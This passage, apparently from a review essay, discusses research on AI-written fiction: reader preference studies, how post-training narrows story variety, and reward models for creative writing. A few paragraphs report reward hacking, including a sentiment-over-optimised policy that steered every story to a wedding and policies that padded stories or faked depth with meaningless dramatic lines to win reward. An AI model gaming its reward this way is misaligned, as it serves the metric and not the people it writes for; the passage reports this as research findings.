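| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices settle the ending | 69% | 46% |
| The ending brings understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| Emotion appears mainly as physical sensation | 81% | 38% |
| The narrator addresses the reader | 7% | 28% |

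These habits are hard to edit away. A program that used only narrative features, not style, scored 93.2 out of 100 at telling human stories from AI ones. After the team had clichés and purple prose rewritten in 278 Gemini stories, the program's score on them fell only from 95.5 to 93.9.

Chatbots may hedge when they answer a contested question, but in their stories they state the lesson and tie up the plot, while human authors more often leave the ending ambiguous. The chatbots' stories seem more cautious in their endings than in their settings. The AI judge described the settings of 88% of Gemini's stories as bleak and oppressive.

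The comparison probably exaggerates how simple AI plots are. A prompt inferred from a finished story leaves out most of its subplots and flashbacks, so a model that follows the prompt will write something simpler than the original. Giving the same prompts to other human writers would have been fairer.

Predictable wording is a weak guide to quality. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured how strongly each passage followed from the text before it, and scored the passage with a reward model trained on experts' preferences. Passages that followed more strongly tended to score lower, but the average correlation was only −0.11 for human writing and −0.08 for models' writing. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores.

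The best-known example of a reward for positive mood is a second-hand anecdote. According to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Paul Christiano described a policy that OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised for positive sentiment, and which ended up describing a wedding party whichever of a set of fiction prompts it was given. It usually reached the wedding by a plausible route, but at least once it ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. The reward measured only how positive the text was, and weddings were apparently the most positive subject the policy found. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who included Christiano, published an experiment that trained models to continue text with positive sentiment, but the anecdote may concern a different training run.

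### Trained writers against three models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether readers dislike the default style. The study had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes compete with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Writers and models worked from the same instructions: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline.

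Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI one without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt. In the other they also saw the author's own passage and chose the closer imitation. Three of the 28 writers and about 20 college-educated general readers, from a pool of 516, judged each pair. No writer judged their own work. The two groups made 10,920 judgements in total.

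The team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. It cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to turn each description back into the original excerpt. The team left the passages the writers had imitated out of the training data.

The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt.

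| AI excerpts | Judged on | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | Quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models | Closeness to the author | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Closeness to the author | 74% | 80% |

The paper's headline results are odds ratios, which make these preferences look larger. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two choices, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so if p is the share of readers who choose the AI excerpt,

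odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The trained writers' ratio of 1.87 for the quality of fine-tuned text therefore corresponds to a probability of 58%, which matches the paper's figure. Chakrabarty and colleagues say these writers had a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing over prompted text, but by the same conversion, the writers chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI one.

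General readers agreed about the quality of prompted text only slightly more often than chance. Their kappa was 0.08, which means that two of them chose the same excerpt about 54% of the time. The trained writers' kappa was 0.41, a little below the 0.47 of ClinAlign's physicians.

RLHF would amplify even this weak preference, so the model's style depends on whose choices the developer collects. If the reference model wrote like a prompted chatbot half the time and like the human writers otherwise, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 would write like the chatbot about 95% of the time if trained on the general readers' choices, and almost never if trained on the writers' choices.

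The two groups also gave different reasons. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the explanations readers wrote in an earlier version of the experiment. General readers mostly cited flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular images.

### Lack of ability, or a default?

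Training the fine-tuned model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, although the AI figure excludes the cost of turning raw text into a publishable book.

The low cost is also evidence that GPT-4o already had much of the necessary ability. At $25 per million tokens, the median cost covers about 3 million tokens of training, a tiny amount compared with what a large model is trained on before release. Imitations were no better for authors with more text. Trained writers praised the idiosyncratic voice of the model fine-tuned on Tony Tulathimutte, who had published only two books. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the prompted GPT-4o's "rather safe and somewhat polite" prose to post-training, and after fine-tuning the model's prose could be as ribald as Tulathimutte's.

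But the experiment did not isolate the effect of post-training, because it included no base model. Fine-tuning on an author's books may remove the model's polite habits, but it also teaches the author's habits. A better test would give a base model the same 20 sample passages that the human writers received. The fine-tuned model also had advantages over those writers, since it had trained on all the author's books and GPT-4o corrected grammar and inconsistencies in its excerpts before anyone judged them.

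Clichés explain only part of the trained writers' dislike of prompted text. The writers were less likely to choose excerpts that an AI detector rated as more machine-like, and cliché density accounted for 16% of this effect. The detector flagged 97% of the AI excerpts before fine-tuning and 3% after.

The reversal also isn't much evidence about tidy plots, because the instructions specified what happened in each excerpt. Elkins (2026) argues in *The AI-Fiction Paradox* that long fiction needs events that surprise readers at first and seem inevitable afterwards. A model that writes a story in one pass, from beginning to end, may struggle to plan such events. As evidence, Elkins cites a test in which models judged claims about novels with 59.8% accuracy when a single sentence was enough to check the claim, but 41.6% when they had to reason across the whole book. However, that test measures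 reading, and a writer who can revise an outline has less to remember.

Elkins also describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers in which one model wrote 11,800 stories for different countries. In most of them, someone in a small town settled a minor conflict by rediscovering tradition and organising a community event. The model could very likely have written other plots. Elkins suggests that safety and preference training may discourage conflict, but only as a hypothesis, because the earlier experiments that produced livelier writing also used different models and settings. The bland prose is probably in large part a default, while the weak plots of long stories may reflect both the default and a lack of ability.

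Hamilton and Mimno tried to trace the lighthouses to Olmo 3's training data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in post-training, or 3.9%, contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% among the preferred stories in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. They speculate that training favours these stories for being safe, since many of the others contain adult content or copyrighted characters.

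The numbers don't yet support that explanation. DPO raises the probability of a lighthouse only if lighthouses are more common in preferred stories than in rejected ones, and Hamilton and Mimno did not count lighthouses in the rejected ones. Many of the training stories also answered specific requests, such as for fan fiction about a video game, so lighthouses could be rare overall and still be common in the few answers to a plain "write a story".

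### Better stories, duller collections

Karouzos and colleagues found that an AI judge preferred individual stories by the post-trained Olmo 3 models to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But after post-training, the variety of meaning among 16 stories written for the same prompt fell by 63%.

Both can happen because the judge compares one story from each model and never sees the other 15. Imagine that a base model writes 16 different stories, the best of which is about a lighthouse, and that a trained model writes that story 16 times. In a random pairing, the trained model wins against 15 of the base model's stories and ties with one, so its win rate is

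(15 + 0.5) / 16 ≈ 97%

The trained model's stories vary little. The reward in RLHF scores one answer at a time, so it cannot penalise a story for resembling the last one. Someone who reads a single story benefits from the training, but an editor who receives 16 may have little use for 15 of them because they are so similar.

The real trade-off may be less severe, because a base model's stories are easy to beat and some of their variety was probably incoherence.

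People who write with AI face a similar trade-off. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the resulting stories as more creative and enjoyable, especially those by less creative writers. Each writer therefore had good reason to accept the help, but the stories resembled one another more than those that people had written alone.

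*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) came closer to testing the effect of post-training. People wrote essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. Most of the effect came from the model's text, while the people's own sentences stayed as varied as before. This suggests that post-training reduced variety, but it doesn't show which stage was responsible.

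AI assistance can narrow ideas as well as wording. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderson and colleagues in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas. All these experiments used older models. Newer ones may write better, but the problem remains if they give thousands of people similar story ideas.

### Reward models for creative writing

Developers want to reward models for good fiction, but they have no correct answer to check it against. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes the first standard dataset of creative-writing preferences, with 43,827 human-labelled pairs. The resulting reward models predict these preferences fairly well. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% agreement for a model that first writes criteria suited to the request and then compares two answers. On the same benchmark, the best conventional reward models reached about 78% and Claude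 3.7 Sonnet reached 73.1%.

A reward model's high agreement with human preferences is only as valuable as those preferences. If the model learns from people like the general readers in Chakrabarty's experiment, predicting their choices better will bring it closer to average taste. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit, and warns that agreement with this model does not establish quality as people would judge it. Another drawback, according to *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), is that existing reward models for stories give a score or a choice without explaining why one story is better.

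A policy can also learn to imitate literary depth. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training as new faults appear, which depends on a person or model recognising each fault. The first penalty for creative writing, added at step 10, was for characters who exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other or mean nothing. Penalties followed at step 15 for garbled fragments, including stray characters from other languages, and at step 25 for stories of well over 2,000 words with unnecessary scenes and epilogues. A later penalty again targeted length, describing repeated epilogues that only restate the theme.

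Directly rewarding originality could replace Elias with another favourite, much as OpenAI's reward for playfulness spread the word "goblin". Using human stories as a standard might help. Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), cited by Russell and colleagues, improved a small model's long fiction by comparing its stories with human-written ones during reinforcement learning. But someone still has to choose the human stories, and writers and general readers would probably choose different ones.

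### The case for a conventional default

Much of the writing people request is not meant to be literature. Someone who wants a cover letter or a notice about new office hours needs clear prose and may be annoyed by an original voice. Even a request to "write a story" could come from a parent who wants a bedtime story. A chatbot that answered with a random sample of Olmo 3's training stories would sometimes produce crude jokes or adult content. When the model knows nothing about the user, a gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper is a reasonable guess at what they want.

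Many readers also like AI prose when they don't know its source. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. Trained writers' disagreement doesn't make these readers wrong. Writers may be tired of phrases that most people have seen less often, and they may value difficulty more than other readers.

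But Chakrabarty's results suggest that general readers can enjoy a distinctive style as long as the writing is good. These readers chose the AI excerpt over the human one 57% of the time when it came from a prompted model, and 70% of the time when it came from a model trained to write like a particular author. The second figure covers only 30 of the 50 authors, so the two aren't perfectly comparable.

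A conventional default style would also be easier to defend if users could easily get a different one. Even when the prompted models had 20 sample passages and a description of the desired style, which few people would supply, the trained writers preferred the human excerpt nearly three times out of four.
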